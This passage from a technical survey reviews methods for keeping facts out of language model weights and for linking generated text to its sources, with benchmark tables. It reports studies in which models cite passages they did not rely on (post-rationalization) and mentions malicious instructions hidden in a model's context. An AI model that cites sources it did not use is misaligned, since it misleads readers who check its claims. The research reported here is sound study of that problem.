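Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter model with one of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. FActScore splits a generated biography into small claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can supply the missing end of a sentence, such as "actor" after "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian".

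| | Ordinary model | LMLM | LMLM, database off | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% | 60.5% |

The LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B, a model with 18 times as many parameters, in the share of claims in its biographies that were supported. About two thirds of the LMLM's claims still lacked support, however, and Llama 2 7B was at a disadvantage because the version tested had not been trained to follow instructions. When asked for a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, it wrote a story about a swordsman.

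The LMLM's biographies of Itakura show where some of the errors come from. When the model reached the year he joined his club, it queried the database, which returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model wrote "2013" anyway. A smaller version got the same result and wrote "July 30, 2015". The larger model also added, without any lookup, that Itakura had played baseball as a boy until an exhibition match changed his mind. A model that has memorised few facts can still invent them because it has learned what kind of phrase belongs in each place.

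Zhao and colleagues also compared the LMLM with RAG, using models of 355 million parameters. The LMLM scored higher on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) and lower on T-REx (58.7% against 75.8%). RAG retrieves whole Wikipedia passages, which cover more than the LMLM's triples and sometimes contain the T-REx sentence word for word. The two systems aren't well matched, though, because RAG used an off-the-shelf GPT-2 that had not had the same training as the LMLM.

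The clearest advantage is in deleting facts. Zhao and colleagues used a standard test with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. To remove 5% of this material, they deleted the matching database entries. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers about the deleted authors from those of a model that had never seen them. The deletion did not harm the model's other abilities, whereas the best competing method, which retrains the weights to forget, did.

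For this test, the researchers fine-tuned an existing Llama model to use lookups and assumed that the database contained every fact about the authors. Deleting a real person's details would be harder, because they may be spread over many entries, and other entries may imply them.

### Queries that are never written out

Triples suit facts such as birth dates, but many facts don't fit into an entity, a relation and a value. Written queries also fail easily if the model words a relation differently from the database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces triples with short stretches of ordinary text, each linked to its source document, and its model searches them without writing a query.

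When the model writes the marker that opens a lookup, software reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next token, and uses it as the query. The software finds the stored entry whose list of numbers is most similar, inserts that entry's text, and lets the model continue.

The model has to learn to produce useful queries. A small language model therefore wrote a question for each marked fact in the training text, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" Let $f_i$ be the model's query at fact $i$ and $q_i$ its representation of the matching question. Training reduces

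$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)},$$

where $k$ runs over all the questions in the current batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the query resembles its own question more than any other. Feldman and colleagues average this with a matching term for the opposite direction, from question to fact, and add a quarter of the result to the masked loss.

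They also paraphrase the inserted values during training. If the text has "21 May 1925", the lookup may return "May 21, 1925", so the model learns to reword what it retrieves to fit the sentence. This helps fluency, but it makes the model unlike a renderer, which never rewords what it retrieves.

The larger of the two models has 360 million parameters and was trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text, with Wikipedia mixed in towards the end. For the tests below, it used a knowledge base of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA consist of short factual questions, and the PopQA questions are about obscure subjects.

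| | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with RAG | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, knowledge base off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6% | 42.5% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA | 18.9% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA | 1.3% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx | 50.5% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| FActScore | 11.9% | not tested | 33.3% | 16.2% |

Co-LMLM did better than RAG on obscure subjects and on SimpleQA's deliberately difficult questions, but worse on general trivia and much worse on T-REx. Feldman and colleagues also tried giving Co-LMLM the retrieved passages on four tests, and the combination beat either method alone on all four.

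They point out that their model's 21.7% on SimpleQA is about the same as GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model has memorised, and they are comparing a small model that has an encyclopedia with large models that don't.

To test whether the new kind of query was responsible for the gains, Feldman and colleagues trained a version that writes its queries in English. It scored only 7.5% on SimpleQA and 25.0% on FActScore, and took 13 times as long to form each query. However, Co-LMLM's queries are harder to check because they aren't written in words. A reader can check the returned text and its source, but not what the query was for. In the Itakura biography, by contrast, readers can see that the query was for a year and the result was a club.

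Most of the remaining errors come from retrieval. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, of which Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases the lookup returned the wrong entry, and in 12 the model never looked up the requested fact. In the other case it retrieved the right answer but failed to use it. Some questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 PopQA answers but made 63 others wrong.

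### Names hidden behind placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* describes a simpler method that needs no database during training. Software replaces names in the training text, such as those of people, places, organisations and products, with placeholders. "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles" becomes something like "Person442 was born in Place861". A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can follow who did what without learning anything lasting about DiCaprio.

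When the model is used, software makes the same replacements in the question and in any source text, the model answers with placeholders, and software restores the names. The last step resembles a renderer, but it protects names, whereas most of the designs described so far mainly protect numbers. The training text keeps its numbers and dates, and the model still generates them itself.

The researchers trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. For each one, they also trained an ordinary model of the same design. The table compares the pair trained on the most text, with 1.7 billion parameters each. LAMA, SQuAD and Natural Questions are sets of factual questions, and HaluBench tests whether a model can spot a hallucinated answer.

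| | Ordinary model | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no source text | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD, no source text | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, source text supplied | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, source text supplied | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, source text supplied | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| HaluBench | 70.4% | 80.3% |

Hiding names almost eliminated the model's factual recall and made it better at using a text. On LAMA, supplying the source raised its score by 42 points, compared with 5 points for the ordinary model. Among models that were trained on 10 billion tokens and could search Wikipedia, hiding names reduced the share of unsupported answers to Natural Questions from 21.5% to 13.2%. When software retrieved passages for the models, the one trained with hidden names declined to answer 19% of these questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

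Damaging the training text in other ways did not have the same effect. Placeholders raised the score on Natural Questions with retrieved passages from 35.7 to 44.9, while swapping names for other names of the same type raised it only to 38.1.

Training on text with placeholders is much less effective once a model has already learned its facts. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model this way, its average recall on LAMA and SQuAD fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, whereas a model that saw placeholders from the start scored 2.9%. To convert an existing model, a company would therefore probably have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

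Without a source text, such a model is close to useless for questions about anything with a name. Even with one, it lacks the background knowledge that readers have about named things. If a passage says that a woman lives in Tokyo, the model needs another sentence placing Tokyo in Japan to answer which country she lives in. The software also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model may treat them as two people.

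The researchers fine-tuned each model on training data for each test. The results therefore show what these models can learn to do with a supplied text, but provide little evidence about how a general assistant built this way would behave.

### What stays in the weights

None of these designs removes all knowledge of the world, and their inventors don't want them to. Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark up their first examples. Their instructions to it distinguish the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep mainly by whether someone might plausibly type a search query to find it.

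| Goes to the knowledge base | Stays in the weights |
|---|---|
| The Battle of Gettysburg was in 1863 | Paris is the capital of France |
| Masuzawa Station is a railway station | A multi-tool is a device that combines tools |
| Led Zeppelin performed "Stairway to Heaven" | Led Zeppelin performed songs |

The right-hand column contains common facts, the meanings of ordinary words, and things that people typically do. In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in a model with a built-in bank of a million readable entries. They reserve a fifth of the bank for facts with a definite truth value, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. During training, the model fills the rest with patterns of grammar and meaning, which the researchers consider too vague to write down in advance.

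Typical associations are the riskiest knowledge to leave in a model's weights. Feldman and colleagues' instructions give "The firefighter extinguished the blaze" as an example of something not to mark, because putting out fires is a firefighter's job. A model trained this way will still associate firefighters with extinguishing blazes, and it may write that a firefighter extinguished one when the record shows only that she attended. The same kind of error turns a patient's cough into "coughing and sneezing." Moving dates and names to a database doesn't prevent these errors, because they come from knowledge that the designers meant to keep in the weights.

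Some specific facts also remain by accident. The software that hides names misses about 13% of them, and a phrase such as "the 44th President" identifies a person without naming him. Feldman and colleagues' markup is more thorough. Claude Opus 5 checked the opening passages of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the markup had missed 19 of 723 facts.

Switching off the database gives a rough idea of how much a model has retained, but the results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues' model could still complete 38.5% of the T-REx sentences, though some of these are easy to guess from context. On FActScore, Co-LMLM without its knowledge base scored 16.2%, against 11.9% for the ordinary model. That doesn't fit the simple account that the facts have left the weights, although vaguer biographies with fewer checkable errors might explain it.

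### Language skill without stored facts

For the separation to work, a model has to learn language well without memorising specific facts. Direct comparisons are encouraging. Zhao and colleagues' model averaged 37.8% on five tests of language understanding and common sense, and its ordinary counterpart averaged 37.7%. This is weak evidence because neither model scored far above the 30.7% expected from guessing. Co-LMLM's result is more convincing. On the same five tests, the version trained on 90 billion tokens scored 55.1% and the ordinary model scored 55.0%.

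*Knowledgeless Language Models* reports that its model averaged 65.8% on seven language tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard benchmark, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary model. The largest drop, from 61.2% to 58.8%, was in judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This drop may be due to chance, but one would also expect the task to be harder with less knowledge of the world.

In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 existing models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, on language skills and memorised facts. They fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the logarithm of model size. A tenfold increase in size added about 7 points out of 100 for language and 14 for facts. Size explained about half of the variation in language scores and 81% of the variation in fact scores. They conclude that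 small models can handle the language while external tools supply the facts.

The average for language conceals a large difference between its parts:

| | Smallest model (135 million) | Largest model (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 79% | 83% |
| Word meaning in context | 50% | 67% |
| Sentence meaning | 41% | 81% |

Grammar barely improved with size, so even a tiny model can write grammatical sentences. But the smallest model did no better than guessing on either kind of meaning. The tests of sentence meaning include entailment, which a model must judge well to avoid unsupported claims. A model small enough to store few facts may therefore be too small to work out what its facts imply.

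The study also can't show whether a model could acquire these skills without the facts, because all 23 models had ordinary training and learned both together. Collado-Montañez and colleagues acknowledge that metaphors, cultural references and specialist terms need knowledge of the world. For example, a model that has only seen a placeholder in place of the battle's name has little basis for interpreting "She met her Waterloo".

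All the models trained from scratch to keep facts out of their weights are small by current standards. The largest LMLM has 382 million parameters, the largest Co-LMLM has 360 million, and the largest model trained with placeholders has 3 billion. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which Ive and colleagues used to select lines from hospital guidelines, has more than 300 times as many parameters as the largest Co-LMLM.

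Co-LMLM was also trained on a small amount of text. SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary model with the same architecture, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many as Co-LMLM, and scored 61.4% on the five language tests on which Co-LMLM scored 55.1%. Nobody knows whether Co-LMLM would still rely on the database for facts if it were trained on that much text.

Turning Co-LMLM into an assistant would involve training it further to follow instructions. This would change the hidden states that the model uses as queries, while the keys in its knowledge base would still come from the older version. Feldman and colleagues have not yet worked out how to keep the queries and keys aligned.

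## Linking each stretch of text to its source

Models that keep facts outside their weights are still small experiments. Many systems instead let the model write the facts itself, usually from retrieved documents, and add citations for readers to check. *Span-level attribution* means linking a stretch of output to the stretch of source that supports it. A renderer that fills in a value can record the link as it does so. For free text, the system must infer the link and may get it wrong.

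### Citation precision and citation recall

Suppose the clinic's annual report contains these sentences:

1. In 2024, the average wait was 41 days.
2. In 2025, it fell to 38 days.
3. The target is 30 days.
4. The clinic employs 38 people.

An assistant writes, "The clinic's average wait fell from 41 days in 2024 to 38 days in 2025", and cites some source passages. *Citation precision* is the share of the cited passages that are relevant to the statement. *Citation recall* measures how well the cited passages together support it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score recall as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. F1 combines precision and recall using the same formula as for extracted words.

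| Sentences cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Citing all four sentences makes the reader check two useless ones. Citing only sentence 2 omits the 2024 figure and leaves the reader to guess what "it" refers to. Under stricter scoring, which counts partial support as none, that citation would get a recall of 0.

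Another model usually makes these judgements. In a sample of 200 statements, Wang and colleagues' automatic judge gave the same F1 as human annotators 81% of the time.

### Choosing the spans before writing

Most systems produce a sentence first and its source second. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) reverse the order:

1. The model copies out the spans of the source documents that bear on the task. Software looks for each span in the documents and drops any it can't find.
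2. The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time. For each, it receives the documents with that group's spans highlighted, along with the sentences it has already written.
4. The group's spans become the sentence's citation.

If $C_{i+1}$ is the next group of spans and $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the sentences so far, the model looks for the sentence $s_{i+1}$ that maximises

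$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1}).$$

The citation is therefore part of the model's input.

Human raters judged a shorter version, in which the model plans and writes in a single response. Slobodkin and colleagues compared it with ALCE, a 2023 method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both versions used Google's Gemini.

| | Questions, whole documents | Questions, spans first | Summaries, whole documents | Summaries, spans first |
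|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Tokens cited per sentence | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Sentences with no citation | 26.9% | 0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

Whole documents have an advantage in the first row, because a longer text is more likely to contain the support. This advantage makes the result for questions more impressive and may explain part of the shortfall for summaries.

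Of the 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support. The missing details often came from the same sentence as a highlighted span or from the one next to it. Choosing the spans first makes the model more likely to use them, but it can still draw on the surrounding text.

### Writing the citations along with the text

Many RAG systems have the model write its own citations. The system numbers the retrieved passages, prompts the model to mark each sentence with the number of its source, and turns each number into a link. The model generates "[2]" the same way it generates any other text. Software can reject a number that matches no passage, but a valid number doesn't show whether the passage supports the sentence.

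These links can be only as precise as the numbered passages. Even a single sentence can include irrelevant details and still lack necessary context, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their example, a system answers that the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site in 1981. It cites a sentence that mentions the designation, then lists irrelevant threats to "the reef" without naming the reef. Chen and colleagues would cite only the clause about the designation, plus the nearest earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

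They annotated 800 examples by this rule. The right citation was one whole sentence in 120 of them, part of a sentence in 280, and several separate pieces in 400. They built the set to cover all three cases, so these numbers don't show how common each case is in practice.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on such examples, some written by other language models, brought its citations much closer to the annotators', raising the F1 for shared words from 0.46 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B trained the same way scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for LongCite, a version of the same model trained to cite whole sentences. The comparison favoured the newly trained model because LongCite had not learned the citation style used in the test. Shared words are also an imperfect measure of support, since a citation that left out only the word "not" would score almost perfectly.

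### Matching a finished text to its sources

A system can also add the links once the text is finished. The simplest way is to compare each sentence with each retrieved passage and link the best match. The comparison can count shared words, which is quick, or use an entailment model, which is more accurate. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is hard to decide how much word overlap is enough, and that entailment models perform poorly when a sentence needs several sources.

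The clinic's report illustrates the second problem. Neither sentence 1 nor sentence 2 alone entails that the wait fell from 41 days to 38. Software has to test combinations of passages to find the pair that does. Five passages have 31 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

### Removing parts of the context

Matching finds text that agrees with a sentence, whether or not the model used it. To find the text that the model did use, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure what happens when parts of the context disappear:

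1. Software splits the context into $d$ sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them and computes the probability $f(v)$ that the model would write the same statement from the rest. Here $v$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which sentences stayed.
3. It repeats this with other random selections.
4. It fits the equation

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i,$$

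with a penalty that pushes most of the weights $w_i$ to zero. The weight $w_i$ is then the score of sentence $i$.

Suppose the clinic statement has a probability of 90% whenever sentence 2 is present and 10% whenever it is missing. The left side of the equation is then about 2.2 with sentence 2 and −2.2 without it. Sentence 2 gets a weight close to 4.4, and the other sentences get zero.

In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences because only two of them mattered much. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 rounds, and that method fails when a fact appears twice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two sentences in a passage name Dispur as the capital of Assam. Removing either one alone changes little, so neither seems to matter. Random removal sometimes drops both, and if the probability falls only then, the two sentences share the weight equally.

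Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on summarizing text and answering questions. With 32 rounds, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing text at least as well as the other methods they tried. One of those methods used the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each earlier token. This method nearly matched ContextCite for one model but did poorly for the other.

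They call this *contributive* attribution because it finds the sources that caused a statement, whereas *corroborative* attribution finds the sources that support it. If the model misread sentence 2 and wrote that the wait rose to 38 days, a search for support would find nothing, but ContextCite should point to sentence 2, where a reader could see the mistake. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

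A high score therefore shows that a sentence influenced the answer, but not that it supports the answer. The scores can still help a model check its answers. Llama 3 8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context.

### Checking a draft and rewriting it

VeriCite goes further than adding links, because it removes statements that fail a check. It works in three stages:

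1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. An entailment model checks each statement against the passages it cites, and software discards the statements that fail.
2. The model goes through the passages one at a time and writes an answer from each useful one. The entailment model checks these statements too, and software marks the survivors with the passage's number.
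3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer and reuses their citation numbers.

Qian and colleagues compared this with simply prompting a model to cite its sources. The table gives overall scores across four sets of questions:

| Model | Citation F1, prompted | Citation F1, VeriCite | Correctness, prompted | Correctness, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
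| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Citations improved for every model, while correctness barely changed. The checks account for much of the improvement. Without them, Llama's citation F1 on one dataset fell from 77.7 to 68.9, and its correctness stayed at 41.6. On 200 questions, citation F1 was higher when a separate entailment model checked the statements (80.1) than when Llama checked its own (73.0).

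These gains may look larger than they are, because researchers often compute citation scores with an entailment model too. A system that filters its statements with one such model is likely to score well with another. The model also reorders and merges statements after they pass the checks, and nothing tests the resulting sentences. The final answer can therefore differ from the approved text, as a rephrased template can.

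### How large the cited passage should be

Short citations seem better for readers, so many benchmarks require models to cite individual sentences. Wang and colleagues tested whether this requirement makes the citations worse. They gave 585 questions and tasks with long documents to four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They divided the documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models always saw the whole document, so only the size of the chunks they could cite changed.

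A model that cites two eight-sentence chunks cites more text than one that cites two single sentences, so the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. They divided the statements into four ranges by this total, which gave 16 combinations of model and range.

In all 16 combinations, a larger chunk size gave better citations than the finest one. The finest size was one sentence when models cited little text, but two or four when they cited more, because single sentences rarely added up to that much text. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and larger in the rest. Moving from the finest size to the best raised citation F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Across all statements, each model's correctness changed by between −2.3% and +4.4% at the chunk size that gave it the best citations.

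One explanation is that a single sentence often depends on the sentences around it for its meaning. In one example, a sentence named the nobleman Alberic III, and later sentences described the relationship in question. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name. When the same sentences formed one chunk, the citation covered them all.

Of the two parts of F1, precision rose with chunk size, while recall typically peaked at a medium size and then fell. When the 120-billion-parameter model cited 16 to 31 sentences, its precision went from 0.31 with chunks of two sentences to 0.85 with chunks of 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that models find the right region of a document but miss the exact sentence, so a larger chunk is more likely to include that sentence. They attribute the fall in recall to irrelevant text distracting the model.

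Some of the rise in precision comes from counting a chunk as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that fully support a statement, but only two are relevant. The citation has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4 if each sentence is a separate chunk, but scores 1 on both if the eight sentences form one chunk, even though the reader sees the same text.

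Wang and colleagues reply that this problem doesn't affect recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, and that recall still fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that chunks can be too large, but it doesn't show how much of the 40% gain comes from better citations and how much from more lenient counting.

Chunk size also changed which models looked best. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the scores were:

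| Model | F1, chunks of two sentences | F1, chunks of four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Llama 70B | 0.398 | 0.677 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.393 | 0.694 |

A benchmark with the smaller chunks would rank the 8-billion-parameter model above both larger ones.

Requiring models to cite single sentences may not give readers the precise links they want. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, they averaged about nine, of which only 30% to 39% were relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine sentences scattered through the document to find the few that are relevant. If the model cites a paragraph instead, the reader has to search within it but is more likely to find the evidence there.

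The best chunk size also depends on the task. For the 70-billion-parameter model, chunks of 16 sentences worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence forms long passages. Chunks of four worked best for questions that combine facts from different places. Choosing one size for each dataset, using half of the questions, raised F1 on the other half by 16% to 30% over single sentences.

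Slobodkin and colleagues' results suggest that short citations can still work if the system chooses them before it writes. Their citations for questions averaged 48 tokens and fully supported 94.4% of the sentences. The two studies used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether the model relied on the source

A source can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document that states this. The citation is *faithful* if the model took its answer from the document. If the model answered from memory and then found a matching document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call *post-rationalization*. The reader sees the same answer and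 link in both cases.

Under one definition, a citation of document $a$ for statement $s$ is faithful if the system retrieved $a$, $a$ supports $s$, and $a$ helped cause $s$. Citation precision and recall measure only support.

Support may be enough for someone checking a single answer, but reliance matters more for predicting how the system will behave. If the clinic corrects its report, an answer that came from the report should change, but an answer that came from the model's memory may not.

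Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to cite its sources. It answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence of anything by itself, so a model that cites what it used should ignore the addition. The model cited the altered passage in:

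- 12% of cases when the passage was random
- 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before
- 55% when the model had already cited it for something else

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a missing control by measuring how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been planted. If the model already cites the passage elsewhere in its answer, counting any citation of it gives 100% without planting. Their rates with planting were lower, at 79% to 90%. This makes the 55% for Command R+ hard to interpret.

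For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is essentially zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The researchers planted four words and counted a case only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage. Such cases made up 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set that used web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models and counted cases differently.

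In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in its prompt.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. This isn't surprising, since these agents get the same reward whichever passage they cite.

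These experiments show that a few words can change which passage a model cites, but they don't show where the answer came from. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the article and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in a passage, the model may cite it simply because it was instructed to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

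Evidence from inside a model points in the same direction. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. The model answered each one twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured the effect on $D$, the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. The score was

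$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}},$$

so copying values into the run with the irrelevant document scores 1 if it fully restores the preference for a citation and 0 if it has no effect.

The question was identical in both runs, but changing the values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The model seems to cite a document largely because the document contains a name from the question.

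Van Dort and Heuss then made the components involved in citing 20% stronger. The model then produced more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers barely changed. The study covers one small model and mostly simple questions, but it suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes.

Links that software adds by matching the answer to sources can't show whether the model relied on those sources, because matching ignores how the model produced the answer. ContextCite measures reliance directly. Having the model choose source spans before it writes makes reliance more likely, since it writes from the spans it will cite, but it can still draw on its memory.

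### Why a link does not restrict the wording

A slot keeps the model from writing a value, and a verbatim span replaces the model's words with the source's, but with a citation the model still writes the whole sentence itself. When it puts the citation at the end of a sentence, it has already chosen the words. Giving the model source spans beforehand makes some words more probable but doesn't rule any out. The link shows the reader where to look, and it is evidence for the sentence only if the source supports what the sentence says.

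The source can be real and relevant and still be too weak. A separate group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, give these examples:

| The source | The sentence that cites it |
|---|---|
| Men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague | Men were more susceptible |
| A person with Ebola typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others | The number is 2.0 |
| A trial studied children with a severe form of epileptic seizure | The claim is about patients with such seizures in general |

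The clinic's assistant could do the same by writing "Waiting times are falling" and citing the sentence about 2025. The source covers one past year, while the assistant's sentence describes a current trend.

Wang and colleagues built 198 pairs of claims to test whether automatic judges notice such differences. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within the evidence and the other goes slightly beyond it. A judge fails if it doesn't give the careful claim a higher score. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed in 47.2% of cases when asked whether the passage supported each claim, and in 24.5% when asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence.

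The researchers chose difficult examples and counted ties as failures, so these figures don't show how often real answers overstate their sources. A simple program that looked for lost qualifications, such as a "may" that had become "will", failed in 23.2% of cases. Its designers wrote its rules for the kinds of overstatement in the test, but it still failed on 43.6% of the pairs in which the stronger claim turned dated or predicted evidence into a statement about the present.

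## What the separation costs in fluency, usefulness and coverage

Designs that give the model less control over wording can protect more of the facts than a citation does. However, they may produce text that reads stiffly or leaves the reader to work out the answer, or they may produce no text at all.

### Template text against neural text

The E2E NLG Challenge asked teams to build programs that describe a restaurant from a few fields, such as its name, food and price range. Crowd workers ranked the outputs of 20 entries and a baseline, five at a time. They judged overall quality with the data in front of them. For naturalness, they saw only the text and decided whether a native speaker could have written it. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) converts the rankings into scores, where higher is better and an average system is near zero. Four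 of the entries show the pattern:

| System | Quality | Rank of 21 | Naturalness | Rank of 21 | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug, neural | 0.300 | 1 | 0.171 | 2–3 | 74 |
| TUDA, handwritten templates | 0.228 | 2–4 | 0.077 | 5–10 | 57 |
| TR2, templates extracted from human texts | −0.078 | 15–16 | −0.243 | 20–21 | 399 |
| Sheff2, neural | −0.457 | 20–21 | 0.211 | 1 | 59 |

TUDA's handwritten templates came close in quality to Slug, the winning system. For one restaurant, TUDA's text ended "It has a low customer rating. It is not family friendly." Slug put both facts into one sentence and scored 72 points, against 56 for TUDA. Neither system had much variety, whereas a set of human descriptions, one for each restaurant, used 542 different words. Templates extracted from human texts restored much of that variety, but their output was among the least natural of all.

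Sheff2 wrote the most natural text, partly because it included little information. Raters who compared its outputs with the data judged that 65% left something out. One short, fluent output wrongly described a coffee shop rated 3 out of 5 as a pub near All Bar One. By contrast, a pattern-matching program found every fact from the data in TUDA's outputs and nothing extra. Human raters thought 19% of those outputs added something. Either result could be wrong, because the program can recognise only the additions it has patterns for, and crowd workers make mistakes.

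TUDA ranked 14th of 21 on measures of similarity to human texts, far below its rank with human raters. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports that rule-based systems in general also scored lower on automatic measures but often did as well or better with people. SymGen's lower BLEU scores on long records are therefore weak evidence that its text was worse. In the 2017 WebNLG contest, a system that combined templates with a grammar beat the eight other entries in human ratings of quality, according to *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021).

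Larger language models have since changed the comparison. In the 2024 GEM contest, Sedoc and colleagues had people rate English texts on a seven-point scale. These are averages over six test sets:

| System | Nothing left out | Nothing added | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| Rules, then a small T5 model | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.07 |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.75 |
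| Rules, then Mixtral 8x7B | 5.89 | 5.66 | 5.98 |

Rules alone now trailed the best system by more than a point in fluency and had no clear lead in accuracy. Adding the small T5 model made the text more fluent but much less accurate. The system with Mixtral, a far larger model, came first on every measure. So a rewriting step does not have to ruin accuracy, although these systems differed in more than model size.

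The ratings probably understate how accurate the rules are. On one test set, people gave the rules 5.41 for adding nothing and gave human-written texts 5.05. Four language models that judged the same outputs rated the rules as equal to the best system at leaving nothing out. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward sentences may have lowered people's opinion of the content too.

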